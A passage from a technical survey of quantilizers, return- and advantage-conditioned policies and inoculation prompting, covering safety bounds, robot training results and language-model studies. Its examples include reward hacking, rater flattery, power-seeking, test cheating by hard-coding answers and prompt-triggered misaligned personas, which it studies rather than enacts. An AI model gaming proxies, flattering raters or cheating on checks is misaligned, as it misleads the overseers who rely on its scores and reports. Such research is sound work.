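- **Mountain Car.** A car between two hills should reach a finish line quickly, but the proxy rewards it for being far to the right. Carey recorded 901 human attempts.
- **Hopper.** A one-legged robot should stay up and move forward, but the proxy rewards it for leaning forward. Two people produced 3,835 attempts in about four hours.
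- **Video Pinball.** The proxy is the game score. The true reward subtracts a penalty for time that the ball spends trapped between two bumpers, where it can bounce indefinitely. The data were 380 human games.

Agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning gamed the proxy on all three tasks and earned less true reward than the quantilizers. On two of the tasks, however, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation. On the third, Hopper, cloning the top 1 per cent did substantially better than cloning everything, but milder filters made little difference. In the abstract, Carey describes quantilization as outperforming the baselines, which is true of the reinforcement learning agents but not consistently of imitation.

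The weak result on Video Pinball is consistent with Taylor's bound, which applied only to that task out of the three. The bound limits the damage from gaming but does not guarantee an improvement over imitation. The top 1 per cent of 380 games is also only about four games, which is very little to learn from, and stronger filtering did not clearly raise even the proxy score. On Hopper, the human attempts with the most forward lean were also better by the true reward, so filtering by the proxy selected good examples. The experiments used only five random seeds per result. They are still fair evidence that filtering demonstrations is safer than maximising a bad proxy, but weak evidence that it works better than copying all the demonstrations.

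### Sampling among high rewards when some are false

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues studied agents whose observed reward is wrong in some states. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. Their quantilising agent explores every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there.

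The proof of its safety assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the agent can reach any state and remain in it, and that high rewards are common. Specifically, at least a fraction 1 − δ of the states must have a true reward of δ or more, for every δ. Let ε be the largest possible fraction of corrupt states. The agent then picks a corrupt state with probability at most ε/(1 − δ), and otherwise earns at least δ per step. Its average true reward is therefore at least

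$$\delta\left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\delta}\right)$$

This is largest when δ = 1 − √ε, where it equals (1 − √ε)². If 0.1 per cent of states are corrupt, the agent loses at most about 0.06 per step compared with the best policy. An agent that maximises observed reward can lose almost everything under the same assumptions.

Everitt and colleagues illustrated the result on a small grid. Goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and one corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs. Softmax Q-learning chooses actions at random, favouring those with higher estimated value. The last row is what an agent would earn by picking at random, with equal probability, among the goal tiles and the corrupt tile and staying there.

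| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Even choice | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

With two or four goal tiles, the quantilising agent did about as well as if it had chosen evenly. With one goal tile and the higher threshold, it did far worse, so the implemented agent apparently did not choose evenly in that case. Results also varied greatly between runs, because a single unlucky choice could leave the agent on the corrupt tile. Softmax did poorly, which shows that randomness alone isn't enough.

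Everitt and colleagues' most useful warning for return-conditioned policies is about tasks in which the agent can't stay in one rewarding state. In these tasks, many different policies may all collect their reward from the same corrupt state, and sampling among them then offers no protection. For example, a delivery log might contain hundreds of high-return runs by different routes, but if they all used the same faulty scanner, choosing among them at random would not help. Everitt and colleagues designed a general agent that samples among policies with different sources of reward, but they say it is unsuitable for practical use.

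### Three ways to ask for a high score

In *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, Marks distinguished three kinds of request: a fixed target, a percentile and an exponential weighting. If the fixed target stays the same during retraining, it produces something like a *satisficer*, an agent that aims for a good-enough result.

Suppose a delivery log contains 1,000 runs. Ordinary runs make up 899 of them and returned 10 each. Another 100 were good deliveries that returned 14 each, and one run gamed the measure by scanning a photograph of the label and returned 19. Exponential weighting multiplies each run's probability by exp(R/λ), where R is its return and a smaller λ means a stronger preference for high returns. The table shows how often each kind of request selects the gamed run, and what would happen if that run returned 100 instead of 19.

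| Request | Gamed run returns 19 | Gamed run returns 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 14 | 0% | 0% |
| Top 10 per cent | 1% | 1% |
| Exponential, λ = 5 | 0.5% | over 99.9% |
| Exponential, λ = 2 | 5% | over 99.9% |
| Exponential, λ = 1 | 56% | over 99.9% |

The percentile request depends only on the order of the returns, so the size of the gamed return makes no difference. With exponential weighting, a setting that looks safe for the returns in the log can fail completely when one run scores much higher. This difference supports Marks's preference for the percentile. The exact target avoids the gamed run only because the user happened to pick a return that no gamed run had.

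A Decision Transformer can implement the exponential version by sampling its target return with the same kind of weighting that the Multi-Game Decision Transformer uses.

### Exponential weighting and the KL penalty

Exponential weighting gives the same result as a common way of training language models, which is to maximise reward minus a penalty for moving away from an original model. Korbak and colleagues (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe the equality for language models, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof for whole trajectories. Let p(τ) be the original probability of trajectory τ, r(τ) its total reward and π(τ) its probability under the new policy. Training maximises

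$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r(\tau)] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{p(\tau)}\right]$$

Define the exponentially weighted distribution as

$$\pi^*(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\lambda}$$

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(τ) = λ log(π*(τ)/p(τ)) + λ log Z. Substituting this into J cancels p:

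$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\lambda\log\frac{\pi^*(\tau)}{p(\tau)} + \lambda\log Z - \lambda\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{p(\tau)}\right] = \lambda\log Z - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The term λ log Z does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so J is highest when π = π*.

The derivation assumes that the policy controls the whole trajectory, as a language model does when it writes a text. In a random environment, the weighted distribution also favours lucky outcomes, which the policy can't produce at will. One commenter on Marks's essay called this an optimism bias, because the agent acts as if the best next state will occur, however unlikely it is. Training directly on J avoids this problem because it averages over the outcomes the environment actually produces.

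A KL penalty also gives weaker protection than a quantilizer's cap. KL divergence is an average of log ratios, so it can stay small while the probability of one rare action rises greatly. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a KL divergence of at most log 10, about 2.3, from its base policy. If the base takes an action one time in a thousand, the quantilizer takes it at most 1 per cent of the time, but another policy with a divergence of 2.3 could take it 43 per cent of the time. This is one reason Cohen and colleagues could find policies that stayed close to an imitator and still earned nearly the maximum reward.

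*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cautions that, in practice, explicit KL penalties often change little compared with stopping training early at the same KL distance. The penalties can yield more proxy reward at that distance, but no more true reward.

### A cap for any request

A quantilizer's bound relies on the top fraction having probability q, but almost the same argument works for any request. Let E be an event that one can check in a finished trajectory, such as "the return was 14". Among the logged runs in which E occurred, the probability of a particular run is

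$$P(\tau \mid E) = \frac{P(\tau)}{P(E)} \;\text{ if } E \text{ occurs in } \tau, \quad \text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Conditioning on E therefore multiplies the probability of any trajectory, and the expected value of any non-negative cost, by at most 1/P(E).

In a deterministic environment, an exact return-conditioned policy with access to the whole history reproduces these probabilities, because the product of its action probabilities over a run is exactly P(τ | E). If the request is for a particular return, P(E) is the return coverage. Conditioning on a return that 30 per cent of runs obtained makes any run at most 3.3 times as likely. If only one run in 10,000 obtained the return, the limit rises to 10,000 times, which leaves almost no protection.

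The cap applies to very good runs as well as disastrous ones. If operators found an excellent route once in 10,000 deliveries, a request that a tenth of runs met can raise its frequency to at most one in 1,000. A user who wants something much better than the log has to make a rarer request, which permits more harm. The guarantees of Brandfonbrener and colleagues weaken as return coverage falls, so the rarer request is also less likely to deliver the return the user wanted.

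A user who conditions on a percentile sets the cap by choosing q. If the user conditions on an exact target return instead, the cap depends on how common that return was in the log, which the user has to estimate.

### The coin and the locked door

The cap can fail badly when chance affects the outcome. Suppose that a coin flip decides whether the office door is open when the delivery robot arrives. If it is open, delivery always succeeds. If it is locked, the robot can deliver the parcel only by forcing the door, which the operators did 1 per cent of the time. In 10,000 logged runs, the results would be:

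| Door | Logged runs | Successful deliveries | Operators forced the door | Conditioned policy forces the door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Locked | 5,000 | 50 | 50 | 5,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 5,050 | 50 | 5,000 |

When asked for success, the policy forces the door in 50 per cent of runs, compared with 0.5 per cent in the data. It forces every locked door because every logged run that succeeded after finding one had forced it. The request looks modest, since 50.5 per cent of logged runs succeeded, and a cap of 1/0.505, or about 2, would limit forcing the door to about 1 per cent of runs.

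Only 1 per cent of the successful runs include a forced door, because the door was usually open, but the policy can't control whether the door is open. Percentile cloning would fail in the same way.

For a run that meets the request, the exact change in probability is

$$\frac{P_\pi(\tau)}{P(\tau)} = \frac{1}{P(E)}\,\prod_t \frac{P(E \mid h_t, a_t)}{P(E \mid h_{t+1})}$$

Here h_t is the history before action a_t, and h_{t+1} also includes the environment's response. Each factor in the product is the chance of success before the response divided by the chance afterwards. In a deterministic environment the two are equal, so every factor is 1 and the cap holds. When the coin leaves the door locked, the chance of success falls from 0.505 to 0.01, which contributes a factor of 50.5. Multiplying that by 1/0.505 gives 100, the observed increase. Each piece of bad luck therefore makes the request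 harder to meet and weakens the protection.

Taylor's original quantilizer avoids this because it can rank whole policies by their expected utility, before chance affects the outcome. Suppose 1 per cent of operators always force locked doors and the rest never do. The top 50.5 per cent of operators then includes all of the forcers, but they make up only 2 per cent of that group, so forced doors occur in only 1 per cent of runs. Kolb (2025), in *Scalable Soft Optimization*, a research proposal for building practical quantilizers, also notes that ranking policies avoids the problem. But return conditioning is practical because it can be broken down into choices of single actions, and Kolb doubts that a ranking of policies can be.

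### Repeated selection

One possible fix is to make the request depend on the current situation, for example by asking for the top 10 per cent of outcomes still available. At the locked door, the policy would then force its way in only 10 per cent of the time, or in 5 per cent of all runs. However, if the policy makes a new top-q selection at each of k decisions, each one can multiply an action's probability by up to 1/q, so the cap for the whole run is 1/q^k. Even a mild selection with q = ½ allows an increase of about a thousandfold over ten decisions.

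According to MIRI's announcement, Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. A commenter on Marks's essay gave the intuition that a series of human-looking actions can add up to a long-term policy that no human would follow. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to multi-step tasks by assuming that the hidden costs at different steps are independent, and gives an efficient algorithm for that case. The assumption fails if the harm comes from a combination of choices. A trader who buys or sells once a minute could produce any of about 10¹⁸ sequences in an hour, and the harmful ones might consist entirely of ordinary trades.

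Retraining repeats the selection too. After one round of imitating the top fraction q, no trajectory is more than 1/q times as likely as in the original log. The second round selects from the new runs and can multiply the probability by 1/q again. After k rounds the bound on expected cost is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}[c] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q^k}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[c]$$

For q = 0.05, the cap is 20 in the first round and rises to 400, 8,000 and 160,000 in the next three. In a deterministic environment with a fixed ranking, k exact rounds select the same runs as a single filter with fraction q^k.

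If the request is fixed and the environment is deterministic, the cap stays at 1/P(E) for any number of rounds. After the first round, the exact policy meets the request every time, so further conditioning changes nothing. This is another reason to prefer a fixed threshold to a rising percentile, at least when the user can name a return that is good enough.

### Where the base distribution comes from

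All of these caps compare the policy with its base distribution, so they are useful only if the base is safe. Demski and Garrabrant ask where a trusted distribution would come from and how to estimate its expected error. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn considers a language model trained on human text and prompted to write as a good person trying to accomplish a task. The model might instead write as someone who only believes they are good. Asking for a more capable person, or filtering more strictly, could lead the model to imitate a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist.

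Jermyn's main worry is that any gain in power reduces safety, and this applies most strongly when q is small. Demski and Garrabrant similarly describe a knob that seems to improve performance as one turns it, until the system fails.

One reader replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems without a generative base, not safer than the base. The reader also thought that the trade-off in filtering mattered less than whether the training data were already safe. That seems right for moderate values of q. A tenfold increase in a tiny risk may be acceptable, but designers who never measured the original risk have little reason to assume that the increased risk is acceptable.

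Jermyn also objects to the amount of sampling required. Getting an output from the top thousandth of an unlabelled model's distribution takes about a thousand samples, and the gain is only about ten bits of selection. Marks answered that return labels remove this problem, because one can ask a model trained on them for that percentile directly, although text from the internet rarely comes with such labels. The reader suggested doing the sampling once and training a second model on the filtered samples.

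Choosing the best of N samples also makes any output at most N times as likely as it would be in a single sample. To make this method harder to game, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes subtracting a penalty from the scores of unusual responses. The system still chooses the response with the highest score, but that response is less likely to be a strange one.

According to Carey, the bound also requires hidden effects to have a limited upside. Suppose that 1 per cent of ordinary actions do a hidden 1,000 units of good and another 1 per cent do 1,000 units of harm. The average hidden effect in the base is zero, but if the proxy ranks the harmful actions highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes only those. The 1/q bound still applies to the harm alone, which averaged 10 units in the base, but the good no longer offsets it. Carey proves that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good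 or bad, only exact imitation of the demonstrations has any guarantee. If the harm is limited but the good is not, either imitation or plain maximisation has the best guarantee, depending on the numbers.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, argue that some decision-makers other than maximizers also tend to keep their options open. In their example, Pac-Man can die at once or survive to eat a cherry or an apple. Three different utilities can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. Death is best in only two of them, so a maximizer usually survives. A quantilizer with q = ⅓ and a base that chooses each outcome equally often behaves the same way. But if the base chooses death 98 per cent of the time and each fruit 1 per cent, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses death at least 80 per cent of the time under every assignment. Random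 sampling from the top therefore does not remove the tendency by itself, though a suitable base can suppress it.

Demski and Garrabrant see no special reason for a quantilizer to build successors that also quantilize. MIRI's announcement gives a partial answer to this concern. If the base makes handing decisions to a maximizer very unlikely, the quantilizer will rarely do it. This protection, like the others, weakens as q shrinks.

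### Setting q from the reliability of the proxy

Some of these objections lose force if there is a principled way to choose q. In *Another view of quantilizers*, Taylor assumes that the proxy U is close to the true utility V on average over the base distribution. If U overestimates V by at most ε on average, selecting the top fraction q can raise the average overestimate to at most ε/q. The guaranteed true utility is then

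$$\mathbb{E}_Q[V] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_Q[U] - \frac{\varepsilon}{q}$$

To see how this would guide a choice, suppose that proxy scores in the base follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

| Fraction q | Average proxy score | Guaranteed utility, ε = 0.05 | Guaranteed utility, ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1.25 | 1.70 |
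| 0.01 | 2.67 | −2.33 | 2.17 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | −46.63 | −1.63 |

Of these fractions, 0.1 is best for the less reliable proxy and 0.01 for the more reliable one. In a deterministic environment, a user of a return-conditioned policy could choose a percentile in the same way, given a good estimate of ε. To get that estimate, someone would have to check a random sample of logged runs against what the designers actually wanted. The sample can easily miss a rare but very harmful run, and missing one matters most when q is small.

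*Soft optimisation* methods limit how hard an agent optimises. Gillen's soft optimisation proposal replaces the single error figure with a learned probability distribution over utility functions. People would label the outcomes of various attempts and use held-out examples to test how reliable the learned distribution is for ordinary behaviour. The agent would then choose the mixture of policies with the best guaranteed value across all the utility functions compatible with that test. In small examples with 40 possible policies, the implied q fell from 0.63 to 0.02 as knowledge of the true utility improved. The best mixture was often a quantilizer, but sometimes it left out the highest-scoring policies because their estimates were too uncertain.

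Leaving out the top scores would address the photographed label directly, since the true value of a single run with an extraordinary return is uncertain. But the method needs people to judge outcomes correctly, and the held-out test gives little information about situations that ordinary behaviour never reaches. The calculation also covered every policy at once, which is impossible for a realistic task. A system limited by its designers' uncertainty would often be less capable than one that ignored it, so the designers would be tempted to relax the limit.

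In 2023, a team at the AI Safety Camp, a research programme, initially aimed to investigate variations of the original quantilizer, according to *AISC team report soft optimization Bayes and Goodhart*. Kolb's later proposal is closer to existing reinforcement learning. It would smoothly cap the return at a chosen threshold, so that an agent gains almost nothing by exceeding it, and combine this with a reference policy that keeps behaviour ordinary. Kolb proposed testing the method against standard KL-style training in environments with planted reward hacks, where researchers could measure both the true return and the gamed one.

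## Conditioning on ratings and advantages in language models and robots

Return conditioning has the strongest guarantees when actions have fixed outcomes, as in text generation. When a language model chooses a word, the next state is always the text so far plus that word. Researchers have therefore been able to apply the method to language models with few changes, treating a text as the trajectory and its rating as the return.

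### Putting the rating in the prompt

A person or an automatic scorer rates each training text. Developers then put the rating at the start of the text and train a model to predict each next token (a word or part of a word). To use the model, they start the prompt with a high rating, and the model continues it the way texts with that rating tend to continue.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training on ratings, can start from the same judgements but uses them differently:

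| Step | RLHF | Conditioning on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | People compare answers, and a reward model learns to score them | The same, or any other scorer |
| Data | The model keeps writing new answers during training | A fixed set of answers, each with its score |
| Training | Make high-scoring answers more likely, with a KL penalty for leaving the original model | Predict each token, given the score |
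| Use | Ask the question | Ask the question and request a high score |

RLHF makes badly rated answers rarer. A model conditioned on ratings learns to write both good and bad answers, and produces the bad ones when the prompt specifies a low rating, so anyone who controls the rating can ask for bad text as easily as good.

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used ratings from the start of training. Their models, tiny by current standards at 124 million parameters, trained on 3.32 billion tokens of general text or Python code. An automatic scorer judged each sentence or line of code, and a special token before each one marked it as good or bad. The three goals were to avoid offensive text, avoid personal information such as email addresses, and follow Python's official style guide.

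They then sampled 4,096 texts from each model. The average probability that a text was offensive, according to a classifier, was 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 when they asked a conditioned model for good text. On code style, filtering, which discards badly rated documents as percentile cloning discards bad runs, did slightly better than conditioning. But on two of the three tasks it reduced the model's general ability more than any other method did. Conditioning mostly preserved that ability, except on a test of writing working programs, where it did worse than ordinary training.

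Labelling helped more when it began earlier in training. For personal information, the number of detected items per character was 0.0013 with labels throughout training, 0.0018 with labels in only the second half, and 0.0023 with labels in only the last tenth. Korbak and colleagues also had another language model spend ten rounds searching for prompts that drew out bad text. The conditioned models resisted up to ten times better than ordinary ones on two of the tasks, but their scores worsened from round to round with no sign of levelling off.

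### Dialogue and instructions

Sodhi, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation*, applied the method to replies that a customer service agent might send. They trained small models on three sets of conversations, had the models write replies, and scored each reply by how similar its meaning was to what the human agent had said. They sorted returns into bins and gave each bin a token. The main reward was 1 for a similar enough reply and 0 otherwise, so they needed only two tokens.

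Offline methods, including conditioning and filtering, raised the average reward by 1.5 to 5 per cent, depending on the dataset. Sodhi and colleagues expected the inability to stitch to matter little here. Two different openings never lead to the same partial text, so there is no shared state like the lobby in the delivery example. They also expected conditioning to beat filtering only if the discarded replies contained something the original model had not already learned.

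Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared the method with RLHF on a model with 8 billion parameters. They collected about 100,000 answers, a third of them written by the model itself, and wrote each answer's reward score into its prompt as a number. Human judges and GPT-4 then compared the trained models on 160 questions. Training the conditioned model took about 12 per cent of the computing resources RLHF needed. Hu and colleagues call the conditioned model better than the RLHF model in the abstract but call the two comparable in the introduction, which is the safer reading because the test was so small.

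One of their examples shows how strongly the requested score can change the answer. When they asked for time-management advice with a score of 5, the model gave a useful list. With a score of 0 it replied with a question, and with −5 it produced a request for computer code. They had standardised the scores, so 5 means five standard deviations above the average, and few if any training answers can have scored that high. The model still gave a useful answer, but the training data did not determine how it would respond to such a score. *A library for safety research in conditioning on RLHF tasks* proposes testing requests like this, for example by asking for 2 when no training rating exceeded 1. A user cannot make such a request if the model was trained with only a good and a bad token.

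### Diversity and the exploitation of raters

Steiner argues for conditioning over RLHF partly on the grounds of diversity. RLHF trains a model to make higher-rated texts more likely, so unless the KL penalty is strong, it removes variation wherever one version scores higher. Conditioning is meant to reproduce the whole range of texts that earned the requested rating, which is useful when a user wants several suggestions. Steiner also argues that requesting an ordinary high score exploits raters less than RLHF does.

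Suppose a model gives three kinds of honest answer equally often, and raters approve of them 60, 58 and 56 per cent of the time. One answer in 1,000 flatters the rater instead and always wins approval. The last two columns show the exponential weighting that RLHF with a KL penalty aims for, with the approval rate as the reward and λ as the strength of the penalty:

| Answer | Original model | Asked for approval | RLHF, λ = 0.1 | RLHF, λ = 0.05 |
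|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, 60% approval | 33.3% | 34.4% | 37.7% | 9.0% |
| Honest, 58% approval | 33.3% | 33.3% | 30.9% | 6.1% |
| Honest, 56% approval | 33.3% | 32.1% | 25.3% | 4.1% |
| Flattering, 100% approval | 0.1% | 0.2% | 6.2% | 80.9% |

Conditioning keeps the variety and nearly avoids the flattery, as Steiner argues. But it barely raises average approval, from 58.0 to 58.1 per cent. Much of this safety comes from weak selection, and RLHF with a stronger penalty would also stay close to the original model.

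Steiner conceded that a policy exploits raters more when asked for a higher score, just as the delivery robot is more likely to scan a photograph when asked for a higher return. Steiner attributes the problem to the policies that get the highest scores, regardless of which method finds them. Steiner also expects conditioning to perform worse in general, because reproducing a whole distribution is harder than finding one good answer.

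There is little evidence on diversity. Korbak and colleagues found that their conditioned models used a slightly less varied vocabulary than ordinary ones, though diversity did not collapse. They left RLHF out of the comparison because their own attempts at it were not competitive, so they did not test whether conditioning preserves more diversity than RLHF does.

### Labelling actions by their advantage

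A single label for a whole run is crude when a robot task takes several minutes, because one fumble lowers the label of every good movement before it. *Advantage conditioning* labels each action according to whether it turned out better than expected from that situation. Kumar, Peng and Levine found in 2019 that conditioning on advantages worked better than conditioning on returns.

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, describe a robot policy that the company Physical Intelligence trained with such labels. It is a *vision-language-action model*, meaning that it takes camera images and a command in words, and outputs movements for a pair of robot arms. The reward is −1 for every step until the task succeeds, with a large penalty for failure. A separate, smaller network learns the value V(o), the average return still to come from observation o. The advantage of an action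 is then

$$A(o_t,a_t) = r_t + \cdots + r_{t+N-1} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

where N is the number of steps to look ahead. Suppose the value network predicts 500 more steps to success at one moment, and 400 more steps 50 steps later. The advantage is −50 − 400 + 500 = 50, so the robot has got ahead of schedule.

Each training example includes the words "Advantage: positive" if the advantage exceeds a threshold, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. At run time the policy always receives the positive label. Amin and colleagues set the threshold so that about 30 per cent of the demonstrations were labelled positive during pre-training, and usually about 40 per cent of the robot's own attempts later. For folding T-shirts, where the early policy was reliable but slow, they labelled only the top 10 per cent positive.

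Pre-training used tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations on many robots. For each new task, the policy first learned from demonstrations of that task and then practised. People marked each attempt as a success or failure and sometimes took control to correct a mistake. Amin and colleagues then retrained the value network on all the data, recomputed the labels and retrained the policy.

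Adding this practice more than doubled successful completions per hour on two tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, and roughly halved the failures. Success rates reached 90 per cent or more on every task except varied laundry. The espresso robot ran for 13 hours straight. Two rounds of 300 attempts at folding T-shirts and shorts, without human corrections, raised completions per hour by 50 per cent. Assembling boxes needed more data, and its completion rate fell after one round, then doubled after two.

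In another test, the policy often folded a shirt with the collar facing down. Training on two rounds of 600 attempts, with no corrections or new demonstrations, raised its success rate to 97 per cent under a rule that the collar must face up.

Amin and colleagues also trained policies on the same data with two other methods: one that gives more weight to actions with high advantages, and PPO, the algorithm behind much RLHF. Both completed far fewer folds per hour. But PPO normally learns from fresh attempts by the current policy, and to train it on old data they had to restrict it to small updates. The results are good evidence that labels work on real robots, but they don't show how much it helps to use advantages rather than returns, because none of the alternatives conditioned on the return.

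### What the advantage label fixes

Advantage labels can remove the effect of luck, but only if they are based on each action's average return. In the earlier gambling task, the average return in the log was −2.17, and the sure payment is the only action with a better average. With labels based on exact averages, the policy therefore takes the sure payment every time. If the labels are instead based on whether each actual return exceeds −2.17, winning gambles also count as positive. They make up half of the positive examples, so the policy gambles half the time and averages −1.38.

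The robot labels fall between these cases. During pre-training, Amin and colleagues subtract the value estimate from the episode's actual return, so the label still includes luck. They acknowledge the extra noise but report that the label works well with large amounts of varied data. In later training, they look 50 steps ahead. Luck within those steps still affects the label, but the value network averages out luck after that point.

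Looking ahead also allows some stitching. Take the delivery log with three equally common kinds of run, and suppose one lookahead covers the trip from the mail room to the lobby. The average return is 6.5 from the mail room and 12 from the lobby. Going to the lobby takes 2 off the return, so it is worth 10. Its advantage is therefore positive, even though the run that went that way returned only 5. At the lobby, the short passage also gets a positive label, so the robot can find the route that no run took. The corridor is worth 8, which is also above the average, so the robot always chooses the lobby only if the threshold is high enough to exclude the corridor.

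Q-learning would value the lobby by its best continuation, but this value network averages over the logged runs. If only one in ten runs through the lobby had taken the short passage, the lobby's value would fall to 8 and going there would count as a mistake. Amin and colleagues accept that a Q-function would be better in principle, but they chose the average because it was simple and reliable. Retraining can correct some of these labels as the robot's behaviour at the lobby improves.

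The labels are only as accurate as the value network. If the network scores a badly folded shirt as nearly finished, the movements that produced that shirt get a positive label. Such an error affects which recorded actions the policy imitates, although an exact policy would still never take an action that is absent from the data. The labels also depend on people, who decide which attempts succeeded. Every human correction is labelled positive, on the assumption that experts always correct well.

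Amin and colleagues can also strengthen the request at run time. They leave out the label in 30 per cent of training examples, so the model learns to act with and without it, and then exaggerate the difference:

$$\hat\pi(a \mid o) \propto \pi(a \mid o)\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid o, \text{positive})}{\pi(a \mid o)}\right)^{\beta}$$

With β = 1, this is ordinary conditioning. In a task with one decision, β = 2 gives the same odds as two rounds of conditioning and retraining with a fixed definition of "positive". High values of β pushed the robot's movements to the edge of what it had learned and could make them too aggressive, so Amin and colleagues relied mainly on the threshold. Even at β = 1, conditioning on a label that 40 per cent of actions receive can make an action up to 2.5 times as likely. The policy is conditioned on the label at every step, so this limit compounds over a run, as it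 does with repeated quantilization.

### Labelling bad behaviour to contain it

Some recent work on language models uses labels that describe the conditions of training instead of the quality of the result. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) labels examples by how the model's work is evaluated, in the hope that good behaviour will generalise to stronger oversight. Its two experiments are deliberately small.

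*Inoculation prompting* labels bad behaviour by adding an instruction to the training prompts that asks for it. Developers remove the instruction when the model is in use. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, but often still in capitals. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction already makes Spanish likely, so training does less to change how the model behaves elsewhere.

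The same trick works on more serious problems. Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave in unrelated conversations, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. Tan and colleagues greatly reduced this effect on three datasets by adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model only on programs that cheated by hard-coding the answer to a visible test. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote more correct programs than it had before training. Instructions that drew out more bad behaviour before training generally gave better protection, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases. But in a test of sycophancy, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as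 if" made the instruction much less effective. Inoculation also made two of six models more likely to misbehave on request.

Korbak's models saw both good and bad labels in training, but in most inoculation experiments every example carries the instruction, so the training data contain no examples of behaviour without it. The model's behaviour once the instruction is removed therefore depends on generalisation, as does a return-conditioned policy's behaviour when a user requests a return that is absent from the log.

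Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that even an arbitrary fixed prompt can confine what a model learns to contexts containing that prompt. Some of the apparent benefit of inoculation prompting may therefore come from changing the prompt after training, which can remove useful traits along with bad ones. The meaning of the instruction still matters. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, instructions that asked for the bad trait worked better than placebo prompts, and strong instructions cut emergent misalignment in three models from about 7 per cent to 0.2 or 0.3 per cent.

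The strongest evidence against relying on inoculation comes from *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to give answers that matched Hitler's biography, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, seven of ten inoculated models gave Hitler's name at most 1 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for models trained without inoculation. With the training instruction restored, the rate was close to 100 per cent. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often triggered the persona, so the effect depended partly on a prompt's resemblance to the training instruction, not on its meaning.

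Training the model on its own outputs reduced this problem. In a test with deliberately false trivia answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned replies when the instruction was restored 11.6 per cent of the time if it had trained on its own answers and 21.6 per cent if it had trained on another model's. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped, but neither change eliminated the problem.

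Reinforcement learning also trains on a model's own outputs, but results there are mixed. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models cheated nearly 100 per cent of the time with the instruction present and almost never after its removal. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), inoculated models still cheated 23 to 45 per cent of the time, depending on the condition, with large differences between runs. Stopping a bad behaviour may also not be enough, because correcting a user's false claim requires giving the right answer as well as not agreeing. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that inoculated models rarely made such corrections.

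Companies already use the method despite these gaps. Anthropic has reported applying it to Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026).

Researchers have tried to make the label harder to trigger by accident. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) invented a token and trained a model with 120 billion parameters on documents describing it as a quarantine in which bad behaviour is allowed. They then trained the model on risky advice with the token in the prompt. Without the token, the model gave risky advice 21 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for a model without the quarantine documents. Similar prompts could still bring the behaviour back, and the gains did not carry over reliably to a smaller and a larger model. Ordinary inoculation prompting also reduced risky advice further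 than this method did.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a way to look for such prompts before release, because the prompts that revived more bad behaviour produced internal signals closer to those of the training instruction. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a more direct repair, which restores the instruction and trains the model to answer as it would have without it.
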